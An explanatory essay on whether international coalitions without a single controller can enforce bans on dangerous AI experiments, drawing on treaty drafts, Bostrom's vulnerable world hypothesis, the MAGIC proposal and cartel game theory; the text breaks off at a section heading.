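# Can an International Coalition Without a Single Controller Enforce Bans on Dangerous AI Experiments?

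## What it means to enforce a ban without a single controller

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would have states jointly ban certain AI experiments, on the grounds that a bad result could be catastrophic and irreversible. Many of these proposals rely on a coalition without a single controller. Its members set a common rule and enforce it on one another, perhaps with a shared inspection agency, but no member or body can compel all the rest. A single controller would have final authority over the activity and the power to stop anyone who defies it. It could be a world authority, or a monopoly project that alone may build the most advanced AI. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that a ban needs such a controller to last. States have nonetheless banned chemical weapons and most nuclear tests without one, with mixed results, and how closely AI experiments resemble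 those cases is an open question.

Interest in joint rules comes from competition among AI companies and among countries. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

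Suppose a coalition forbids its members to train any AI model above a certain size (training is the long computation that produces a model). One member's satellites show a warehouse in another member's territory that gives off far more heat than its stated business would explain. An engineer who has fled the country says a secret training run is happening inside. Who acts on this evidence, and how fast?

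*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, contains a draft treaty that sets out a procedure for each step. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A state that suspects a violation notifies the suspected state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the first state can ask an Executive Council for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any site at another party's request. Once the council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members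 disable the facility themselves, by force as a last resort.

The council decides by consensus, and at the start its only members are the United States and China. If the warehouse is in either country, the inspection needs that country's vote. If that country refuses, the only remaining option is a clause that lets any member act alone on credible evidence.

### Detecting, judging, punishing

To enforce a ban, someone has to detect a possible violation, decide whether it breaks the rule, and act on that decision. These are separate jobs, and a coalition can give any one of them to a central body while its members keep the others.

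Detection can be more or less centralised. Under the missile treaties of the late Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other through agreed visits and "national technical means", the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence. Detection of diverted nuclear material is far more centralised. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the world's nuclear inspectorate, runs over 1,400 surveillance cameras and keeps more than 23,000 seals on equipment and material. But the agency also relies on intelligence from its member states. Scher and colleagues note that states supplied satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared enrichment work.

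Judging whether someone has broken the ban is hard because the evidence is rarely clear. A data center that runs an existing chatbot for customers, which a ban may well permit, looks much like one that trains a forbidden model when seen from outside. Without a central judge to give a verdict that everyone can act on, each state reaches its own, and states friendly to the suspect have reasons to clear it. Detecting and judging together make up verification.

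People who doubt that a coalition can work usually have punishment in mind. Punishment is enforcement in the narrow sense, meaning whatever makes breaking the rule impossible or leaves the violator worse off once others know of it. The American strategist Fred Iklé thought that arms controllers of the time neglected it. "Yet detecting violations is not enough," he wrote in 1961, in a passage quoted by Roberts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé had argued that the risk of being caught deters a cheat only if the consequences outweigh the gains. He listed four kinds of consequence: world opinion turns against the violator, the injured country reacts politically, it takes military steps to restore the position it would have held with no agreement, or it goes further than that.

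Restoration is an awkward remedy for an AI ban because the other members would have to restart the experiments they thought too dangerous to run. It also comes too late if the cheating member has already won a decisive advantage, a gain so large that the others can no longer punish it.

Some punishments, though, need neither force nor police. Hathaway and Shapiro, two legal scholars at Yale, call one kind outcasting, in which a community denies the disobedient the benefits of cooperation and membership. Their paper *Outcasting* (2011) describes its use in medieval Iceland, canon law and modern public law. Their shorter piece, Opinio Juris' *Outcasting* (2011), gives the example of the World Trade Organization, which judges disputes centrally but leaves the injured state to withdraw trade benefits from the offender. Outcasting works only where there is something worth withholding, which in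 AI may be specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty.

If nobody can compel the members, an agreement lasts only while each member prefers keeping it to breaking it and facing the others' response. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing. The threat of outcasting or retaliation helps make it so, but only if the punishers would actually carry it out.

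The arrangements on offer differ mainly in how many of these jobs they centralise.

| Arrangement | Who detects | Who judges | Who punishes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual monitoring only | Each member | Each member, for itself | Each member | US–Soviet missile treaties |
| Shared inspectorate without force | A common agency, with members' help | The agency reports; states draw conclusions | Members | IAEA |
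| Council with vetoes | A common agency and members | The council, unless a member blocks it | Members, with or without the council's backing | Scher and colleagues' draft |
| World authority that owns the activity | The authority | The authority | The authority | A US plan of 1946 for atomic energy, never adopted |

Real institutions span more than one row. The IAEA has no force of its own, but it can report a state to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold vetoes. Current practice in AI belongs above the top row because the companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits," according to AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN members to explore something close to the shared inspectorate, which would set standards, enable verification and convene states once AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Leaders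 of twenty countries and the European Commission signed the call, and the President of the Republic of Finland published it that September. It does not ask for a power to punish, and neither the United States nor China is among the listed signatories.

A world authority would remove the veto, but centralization would not by itself help it find the warehouse sooner. If a well-armed state barred its inspectors, the authority would need more force than that state has.

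### Which experiments

A current AI model is a set of numbers, hundreds of billions or more, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In training, a computer adjusts these numbers automatically, using vast amounts of text and other data, until the outputs improve. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. AI chips are processors specialised for that arithmetic. Algorithms are the methods for laying out the model, adjusting the numbers and ordering the data. Better algorithms produce a more capable model with the same compute.

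Very large training runs are the easiest experiments to define, and proposals usually start there. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take around a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and would need about two years to reach 10^24. Ten thousand of them, running at half their top speed, would reach 10^24 in under three days, less than the five days a suspect would have under the draft to explain itself. The detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and the moment others can act on it, therefore matters a great deal for runs near the limit. It matters less for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would keep the same ten thousand chips busy for most of a year. Companies passed the proposed limit long ago, and MIRI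 counts about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025.

A cap on training runs would not be enough by itself, because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, so a model that was once illegal to train could be trained with too little compute to be monitored. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

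So the draft also restricts research into stronger general-purpose algorithms, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. It exempts applications such as medical diagnosis. The draft uses "restricted research" for both prohibited research and research that may continue under monitoring, while *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses the term only for prohibited research.

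The newest target for a ban is AI that improves its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the companies concerned, describes recursive self-improvement as AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He reports that it has been the main force behind much faster progress since roughly the summer of 2026. AI Safety Connect, a civil society group, wants governments to limit the practice until it can be done safely. It is an unusual thing to ban because the forbidden act may be the everyday use of an existing model to write code and propose experiments. Training a huge model, by contrast, has a clear start and uses a lot of electricity. Scher points out that most AI research now takes both human experts and compute, but that once models are good enough at it, a secret project will need only compute.

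### Who might break the ban

The warehouse belonged to a member that had signed the agreement and then cheated. The other members have some leverage over such a member because it has accepted inspections and has benefits to lose. But it also knows exactly what the inspectors look for, and it may have a vote on whether they come.

A state that never joined the coalition has broken no promise and has no obligation to admit inspectors. The members must rely on their own intelligence agencies to see what it is doing, and on export controls, sanctions or force to stop it. A member can also leave, as North Korea did when it withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a bomb.

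Private groups, such as a company, a few ideologically driven academics or a criminal network, all operate on some state's territory. If that state is willing to enforce the ban, it can do so through ordinary policing, because it is already a single controller within its borders. Criminal law may greatly reduce the amount of banned research. Scher guesses that prohibition would cut the total effort going into frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Established companies are easy to find and mostly obey the law. A handful of researchers with a new idea and modest hardware would be harder to find, though they are also likely to progress slowly unless the idea is very good. If a government quietly protects a private group, the coalition faces the same problem as with a member state that cheats or a state that never joined.

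### How well the ban has to work

People who argue about whether coalitions can enforce bans often seem to apply different standards of success. The strictest standard is that no violation ever happens. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". By that standard, the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model, because India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after leaving. A world authority would also fail if its inspectors missed a single secret project.

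Under a looser standard, a ban is enforced if violations are few and slow to occur. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does well by this standard, since analysts generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been.

The aim may instead be a delay of months or years. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might have gained about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese agreement not enforced on other countries might have gained a couple of years. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what one expects to happen when it ends. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He wants speed limits, beginning with a promise that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The mathematician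 Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's earlier plan to slowing a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After seeing the 14-day figure, Häggström (2026) concluded in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that his comparison had been too generous.

The strict standard is somewhat easier to meet than it sounds, because it applies to the catastrophe and not to every breach of the rule. Scher and colleagues set their limit of 10^24 FLOP below the level at which they expect danger from current algorithms. A secret run of twice that size would break the treaty but probably harm no one, and the other members would have time to find it and respond. A ban that is sometimes broken can therefore still prevent the catastrophe, as long as the margin between the legal limit and the dangerous level is wide. Nobody knows how wide it is,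 and every improvement in algorithms narrows it.

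## The argument that only a single controller can enforce a ban

The case for a single controller usually starts from a technology with no margin left between the legal limit and the dangerous level, so that one forbidden experiment, completed anywhere, could cause the catastrophe. A ban that someone breaks every few years would then be useless.

1. With some technologies, a single success by anyone is enough to cause disaster.
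2. Someone will always try, whether from malice, from ambition or in the mistaken belief that the attempt is safe.
3. States with no superior above them cannot reliably stop one another, or stop people who live under one another's protection.
4. So only a central authority that can stop anyone will prevent the disaster.

The fourth statement does not quite follow from the first three. If those are true, a coalition will eventually fail, but a central authority might fail too. The fourth follows only if a central authority would stop every attempt, or nearly every attempt, for as long as the danger lasts.

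The third premise is a version of Thomas Hobbes's argument in *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes wrote that people with no common power over them live in fear, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Promises do not help, since whoever keeps a promise first has no assurance that the other side will follow. His remedy was a sovereign strong enough to make people keep their word. Hobbes noticed that kings stand in the same position towards one another, but he did not propose a sovereign over them. He thought that states at war could still protect their subjects' work, so anarchy was bearable among states but not among individuals. Nuclear weapons made that harder to believe, and one response was the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body ownership of the dangerous parts of atomic energy.

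### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. If one person in a million would use such a bomb whatever the penalty, the threat of punishment would not deter about 8,000 people worldwide.

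The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means that at least 15 percent of the world's people die, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three features. States cannot police their territory well enough to make it almost impossible for small groups to do things that nearly everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake. People and states also have many different motives. Many pursue money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

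The first two features are gaps that have to be closed separately, because a state with perfect control over its citizens can still run the forbidden experiment itself.

Bostrom sorts black balls by who would use them and why. The homemade bomb is dangerous because it would give destructive power to people nobody can deter. Other technologies are dangerous because they give powerful actors ordinary reasons to do something terrible. He puts a race to build superintelligence in this second group, since a leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who will take greater risks. As long as forbidden AI experiments need thousands of chips, they look mostly like this second case. That weakens the second premise, because a government that races out of fear may stop if it can see that its rivals have stopped, or if it expects them to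 punish it for continuing. As the experiments become easier, they become more like the homemade bomb.

The second premise can hold even if everyone means well, though. Bostrom and colleagues have described a "unilateralist's curse". When many parties share the same goals but judge the evidence differently, and any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic party decides for everyone. With enough parties, someone will almost certainly go ahead, even if the decision is very unwise. A laboratory that sincerely believes its experiment is harmless is a good example of such an optimistic party.

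Bostrom's paper describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when they see something suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output, but he does not recommend building it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He also declines to judge whether surveillance and global governance would be good on balance. He claims that the hypothesis is a reason in their favour, with a strength roughly in proportion to its probability. He suggests that one might start with narrow measures, such as tracking laboratory equipment and checking the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous biology.

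Bostrom believes that general protection requires closing both gaps, and he doubts that the world can wait until a specific danger appears. International agreements can take decades, because holdouts delay them and governments change their minds. His main evidence is the Cold War, in which two superpowers lived with the risk of annihilation for decades. In his view, their efforts to reduce that risk produced only limited disarmament, and the threat remains. He mentions in a note that states did solve ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol.

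The Cold War example shows that states may fail to agree on a ban, but not that they would be unable to enforce one after agreeing, so it is weaker support for the third premise than it first appears. Economists who study repeated games have shown that rivals who expect to keep dealing with each other can sometimes enforce limits on one another without a court above them. Bostrom himself allows that the necessary governance could come from either "powerful multilateral institutions" or one dominant power.

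### When a coalition counts as a singleton

People who argue for central control often use Bostrom's word "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. This is much broader than a world-scale version of the sovereign in *Leviathan*, who is a person or an assembly. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify.

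Bostrom also counts a universal moral code as a singleton, as long as it is demanding enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour. He imagines a code that tells its followers to favour others who follow it. If enough people adopt it and can monitor compliance, everyone else benefits from joining, and the code spreads to them too. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) likewise lists "global norms that include effective provisions for their own enforcement" as a possible singleton.

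A coalition that successfully enforced a ban on AI experiments would come close to fitting that description, because it would have a common norm and a working way to enforce it. A purist could object that a real singleton solves global coordination problems in general, not just one. But on the wide reading, "only a singleton can enforce a ban" is nearly true by definition, because anything that worked would count as a singleton. Someone who defends coalitions and someone who says the world needs a singleton may therefore not disagree.

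The two sides would disagree even if they defined their terms the same way. Defenders of a single controller hold that unless some body can compel the most powerful states, violations will be too frequent or take too long to detect, however well the members design their inspections and penalties. That is a claim about how states behave, and it could be true for AI but false for chemical weapons.

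### One permitted developer

The most direct application to AI is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes a single international facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.) Everywhere else, members would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit Scher and colleagues later put in their draft treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues argue for a monopoly because checking a finished model may come too late. If a system can gain dangerous abilities during training, overseers have to watch it throughout and be able to abort the run.

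A monopoly makes violations easier to judge. If any large run outside the facility is illegal, an inspector who finds one does not have to work out whether it was safe. A monopoly also gives states a reason to join, because MAGIC would share medical and scientific breakthroughs, and later economic gains, among all members.

MAGIC is less centralised than its name suggests, because the member governments would enforce the ban. They would order cloud-computing companies to block large runs, verify that other members do the same, and withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from states that stay outside or cheat. Since a coalition would have to protect the consortium's monopoly on research, the proposal depends on the third premise being false, or at least overstated. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside political feasibility and suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin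 with bans of their own.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that the consortium also administer the cap on compute and maintain a "kill switch", a system for detecting an emergency, raising the alarm and quickly halting a training run or withdrawing a model. Officials would run drills and measure how long a shutdown takes. This could shorten the delay in countries that cooperate, but it would do little to stop a government that had decided to leave and had guards around its data center.

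The facility could also become a source of the danger. Hausenloy and colleagues want it to find ways to get today's capabilities from smaller, better-understood models. They admit that if those methods leaked, someone could apply them to the largest models and get a much more capable system. They also expect algorithms to improve elsewhere, which would force MAGIC to keep lowering its limit.

### The arithmetic of leakage

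Suppose people make *n* attempts a year to run a forbidden experiment, and each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none succeeds in *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). With ten attempts a year and a 1 percent chance of success for each, the chance that none succeeds in the first year is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. That chance falls to just under 50 percent over seven years and to 0.99^200, or about 13 percent, over twenty.

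| Attempts per year | Chance that each slips through | No success in 1 year | No success in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 90% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99% | 82% |
| 1 | 1% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 99.5% | 90% |

The formula does not depend on who enforces the ban, so it is not by itself an argument against coalitions. A world authority that let 1 percent of attempts through would face the same 13 percent. To do better, it would have to catch a larger share of attempts or cause people to make fewer of them.

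A single controller might be able to inspect a suspicious warehouse the same day, because it would need no one's vote. It could also remove the main reason for governments to cheat, which is fear that a rival will get there first. But the improvement would have to be large. To have a 90 percent chance of preventing every violation for twenty years, with ten attempts a year, the controller would have to stop all but about one in 1,900 attempts, which is better than any police force does against ordinary crime.

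The numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured either rate for AI experiments. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a method of hiding that worked once may work again, while inspectors learn from a failed attempt what to look for, and the failure may deter others. The result also depends a lot on how long the ban must last. For a five-year ban, the first row of the table gives about a 60 percent chance that no attempt succeeds.

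A successful violation also might not cause a catastrophe. If only one in ten completed experiments would cause a catastrophe, rather than all of them, the chance of avoiding one for twenty years rises from 13 to 82 percent. The first premise assumes that this fraction is close to one. If it is, even very good enforcement only delays a catastrophe, whether a coalition or a single controller provides it.

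### Critics of the premises

The economist Robin Hanson responded to Bostrom in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in technology were warning that small groups could do more and more damage, but Hanson had not seen a data series that showed this. He also thought extreme cases were a poor basis for policy, because for every unlikely but terrible scenario that would justify more governance, there may be another that would justify less, and nobody has a good way to weigh them. He objected that Bostrom looked for new benefits of global governance but not for new harms, saying the harms were already well known.

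The missing trend does little to weaken the hypothesis, which is about what a future invention might do. A chart of bomb damage up to 1944 would not have predicted Hiroshima. Hanson's point about extreme cases is harder to answer, because the outcomes to compare are a catastrophic experiment and a permanent world tyranny, and there is no record of either.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, proposes a rival Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He does not insist that it is true, and he takes the vulnerable world seriously enough to doubt that open, aggressive basic research should continue forever. But he argues that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on circumstances as well as physics.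 For instance, a new pathogen causes a pandemic only if people's immune systems cannot cope with it. Defences can therefore make an otherwise ruinous technology survivable, and many parties can build them without obeying a common authority. Nielsen would like markets and liberal institutions to reward protective technology, perhaps with a tax on AI companies for the dangers they create. Bostrom also favours speeding up protective technologies, but argues that this is no solution where the defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or where attackers keep the advantage permanently.

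The number of attempts may depend on how the world is governed. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy civilization. (Ye Wenjie is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees her father beaten to death in the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade.) Expanding surveillance could then radicalise more people, which would seem to require still more surveillance. In the table's terms, if a controller halves the leakage rate but doubles the number of attempts, just as many attempts succeed. Ćirković's evidence for the size of this effect is thin, as his central example is fictional. He does not reject Bostrom's remedies outright, but he would first map which technologies are likely to be dangerous, so that researchers can avoid them.

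### The risks of central control

A controller that can stop any state from running an experiment can probably stop it from doing other things. Bostrom concedes that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. AI makes this danger worse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that attempts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands could overcorrect and produce an entrenched totalitarian regime. Today a dictator needs many willing informers and officials. AI could do much of their work, and it could help a regime survive the death of its leader, which is often when such regimes fall.

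Bostrom replies that the controller needs only narrow powers, for activities that a very large majority opposes. He adds that a system designed carefully in calm times might prevent a government from building a more brutal one in a panic. He also suggests designing the surveillance to work only when several independent parties give permission. This would make abuse much harder, but it would also give those parties a veto. If the United States and China both have to consent before anyone can look inside a data center, the controller has the same problem as the council in Scher and colleagues' draft. Any safeguard strong enough to stop the controller seems to turn it partly back into a coalition.

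Central control also creates a single point of failure. Bostrom wrote in *What is a Singleton?* that when a state goes bad, other states limit the damage. They overtake the badly run country or intervene in it, take in its emigrants, and show its people another way to live. If a singleton goes bad, none of this help is available. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies, although a bad one could abolish them.

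The same arithmetic can include this risk. If a coalition lets 0.2 percent of attempts through and a world authority lets through 0.1 percent, then with ten attempts a year, the chance of twenty years without a successful attempt is 67 percent under the coalition and 82 percent under the authority. But if there is also a 1 percent chance each year that some faction captures the authority and cannot be removed, the authority's chance of avoiding both outcomes falls to 67 percent, the same as the coalition's. These rates are invented too, and people will disagree about whether a permanent tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe. Still, a comparison that includes the coalition's small annual risks should also include the controller's.

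A single controller's own research may also be harder to monitor. Rival states in a coalition have a motive to watch one another, but a monopoly may have no rival with access. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC cut off from the internet, with its scientists divided into compartments and facing prison if they reveal secrets. These rules would help keep dangerous methods secret, but they would also make it hard for member states to learn of a reckless experiment there. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a project under the direct control of the US government, warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than the status quo. Hausenloy and colleagues mention an alternative with up to about ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. The laboratories could presumably check one another's work, but secrets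 could leak from more places.

The most dangerous part of central control may be establishing it. One route is for a single country to win the race and impose its will. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) objects that a national project concentrates a great deal of power and could undermine democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for the United States to race are also reasons not to. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and if states care above all about survival, then the race raises the risk of losing control of the AI. It also raises the risk of war between great powers, because a rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished.

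States could also create a single controller by consent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a global AI project would require a perhaps unprecedented level of coordination between states, and that it could become powerful relative to any one of them. The need for coordination is a problem for the argument, because governments that can cooperate that much might well be able to enforce a ban without the project. A defender can reply that founding an authority takes cooperation only once, whereas a coalition needs it every year, but this is true only if the members also give the authority enough military power to overrule them. Until they do, the authority depends on their continued support, as a coalition does.

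Bostrom thinks a catastrophe could create the necessary support, as two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But neither of those bodies could compel a great power, and with some technologies the first catastrophe would leave no chance to respond. An intermediate option is to develop the ability to set up a singleton, or intensive global surveillance, and use it only if the world turns out to need it. Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn call this "conditional stabilization", according to *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary of their paper. The means of control would have to exist in advance, and Bostrom accepts that this alone makes oppression more likely, since a later government could use them for its own purposes.

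## Cartels: how rivals hold each other to limits no court will enforce

A price-fixing cartel is a group of competing companies that agree to charge more, or sell less, than each would on its own. All of them profit from the agreement, but any one of them would profit more by secretly undercutting the rest. In the United States and the European Union, nearly all such agreements between private companies are illegal, so a member that loses sales to a cheating partner cannot take it to court, and the authorities want to break the cartel up. If rivals can still restrain one another for years, then parties with no authority above them are better able to enforce agreements than Hobbes thought.

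Cartels are a fairly clean test of whether rivals can hold each other to limits without a court, because their members clearly want to cheat. A state that keeps a treaty may never have wanted the forbidden weapon, but a chemical company always wants more sales. However, cartel members live under governments that stop them from destroying each other's factories, so their history is a poor guide to disputes that could end in war.

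### When complying pays

Suppose each member decides every month whether to comply. If all comply, each gets a payoff *R*. A member that cheats while the others comply gets a larger payoff, *T*. If everyone cheats, each gets *P*, which is smaller than *R*, and a member that complies while the others cheat gets the least. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if the members play only once, each does better by cheating whatever the others do.

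Repetition changes the calculation, because cheating now can cost a member the others' cooperation later. Let *d*, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of payoff next round. A patient member that expects to be around for a long time has a *d* close to 1. Suppose also that the others answer any cheating by cheating for ever, but need *k* rounds to notice and react, so *k* is the detection lag. A member that always complies gets *R*/(1 − *d*) in total. A cheater gets *T* for *k* rounds and *P* from then on, which comes to *T*(1 − *d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*) + *d*^*k* × *P*/(1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good when

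*d*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48, the agreement holds without outside enforcement if the lag is six rounds, but not if it is seven.

| Setting | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|
| *d* = 0.9, *P* = 1 | 6 rounds |
| More patient members (*d* = 0.95) | 13 rounds |
| Less patient members (*d* = 0.8) | 3 rounds |
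| Harsher punishment (*P* = 0) | 8 rounds |
| Milder punishment (*P* = 2) | 3 rounds |

Patience matters a lot, and harsher punishment adds little extra time. The result also requires a game with no known last round. If everyone knows when the agreement ends, nobody has a reason to comply in the final round. A threat to stop cooperating afterwards is therefore empty in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A ban on AI experiments would have this problem to some extent if it had a fixed expiry date.

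Cartel members punish a cheater by going back to competition. In an AI ban, that would mean restarting the dangerous experiments, so a low *P* would have to come from sanctions or outcasting.

### A prize that ends the game

A cheating cartel member wins some extra sales, and its partners are still there afterwards to retaliate. The worry about AI is that a cheater might win a decisive advantage. Suppose a cheater still undetected after *k* rounds wins, with probability *q*, a prize worth *V* that ends the game. If it fails to win, the others catch it and punish it as before. Complying is now at least as good only when

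*R*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *T*(1 − *d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*) + *d*^*k* × [*qV* + (1 − *q*)*P*/(1 − *d*)].

With the same payoffs, a lag of three rounds and a prize of 100, complying forever is worth 30. The cheater collects 13.55 during the three rounds, and its total expected payoff is 20.84 + 65.61*q*, where *q* is its chance of winning outright. This exceeds 30 once *q* is above about 14 percent. Beyond that threshold, a three-round lag is too long, although it is half of what the members could tolerate before. With a prize of 1,000, the threshold falls to just over 1 percent.

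Cutting the lag to one round raises the threshold for the prize of 100 to only about 20 percent. This figure understates the value of fast detection, because a project with less time is also less likely to succeed, which lowers *q*. Punishment after the event has very little effect in this version of the game, because a winner can't be punished.

The result changes if the cheater thinks completing the experiment could be a disaster for itself too. If completing it would kill everyone, and that outcome counts as zero, cheating is worth at most 20.84 and no value of *q* makes it attractive. If the cheater thinks disaster and victory are equally likely, the prize is worth 50 on average and the threshold for *q* rises from 14 to about 31 percent. A cheater that is certain to finish the experiment would prefer to comply only if it put the chance of disaster at 77 percent or more, or 39 percent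 or more if it counted disaster as a loss of 100.

Evidence that an experiment is dangerous can therefore partly replace inspectors, provided the potential cheater believes it. As with the unilateralist's curse, the outcome depends on the most optimistic member's estimate of the danger.

A government that takes the danger seriously but distrusts its rivals may be harder to hold to a ban than one that trusts them. Suppose a member thinks there is a 5 percent chance each round that somebody else's secret project will end the game and leave it with nothing, whatever it does. It would then value the future less, as if *d* had fallen from 0.9 to 0.855. Even without a prize for the member itself, the longest tolerable lag drops from six rounds to four.

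### Secret price cuts and false alarms

The calculation so far assumes that members eventually learn for certain who cheated, but the economist George Stigler argued in an influential 1964 paper that they often do not. A company can keep its official price and secretly give one customer a discount. Its rivals see only that they have lost some business, which happens for many innocent reasons. Stigler thought secret price cutting was the greatest obstacle to collusion, apart from new companies entering the market. He also thought large customers made it more tempting, since one secret deal could win a big share of the market.

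*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how price wars can help sustain a cartel. Many economists had taken them as proof that cartels were bound to collapse. In the model, companies see the market price but not one another's output, so they can't tell whether a low price means that someone has produced too much or only that demand was weak. They agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

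In the model, no company ever cheats, and every company knows this. Price wars still break out when demand is weak. The companies have to go through with them, because if a low price caused by weak demand went unpunished, one caused by cheating would too, and cheating would become safe.

A simplified version with the payoffs used above gives a rough idea of how much time members would spend fighting. Let a warning signal appear with probability *b* in a round when one member cheats and with probability *a* when nobody does, and let each warning set off a fight of *L* rounds in which all members cheat. The threat of a fight deters cheating if *d*(1 − *d*^*L*)(*b* − 2*a*) ≥ 1 − *d*. Suppose *b* is 60 percent. If *a* is 10 percent, the fights must last four rounds, and honest members spend about 29 percent of their time fighting. If *a* is 20 percent, the fights must last eight rounds and take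 up about 62 percent of the time. When *a* is above roughly 24 percent, even a permanent fight does not deter cheating, because an honest member would suffer so many false alarms that it has little left to lose.

A ban on AI experiments would have its own false alarms, such as a warehouse giving off heat that turns out to be an ordinary data center. Better evidence lets members respond to violations sooner and deter them just as well with fewer, milder punishments.

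The folk theorem shows that cooperation can happen, not that it will. In the version that applies to cartels, if players are patient enough and the game has no end, any level of profit between zero and the most the group could earn together can be stable. Permanent cheating by everyone is also stable, because cheating is the best reply for a player who expects the others to cheat. The theory does not settle which outcome a real group of rivals will reach, so one has to look at what they did.

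### How long cartels last

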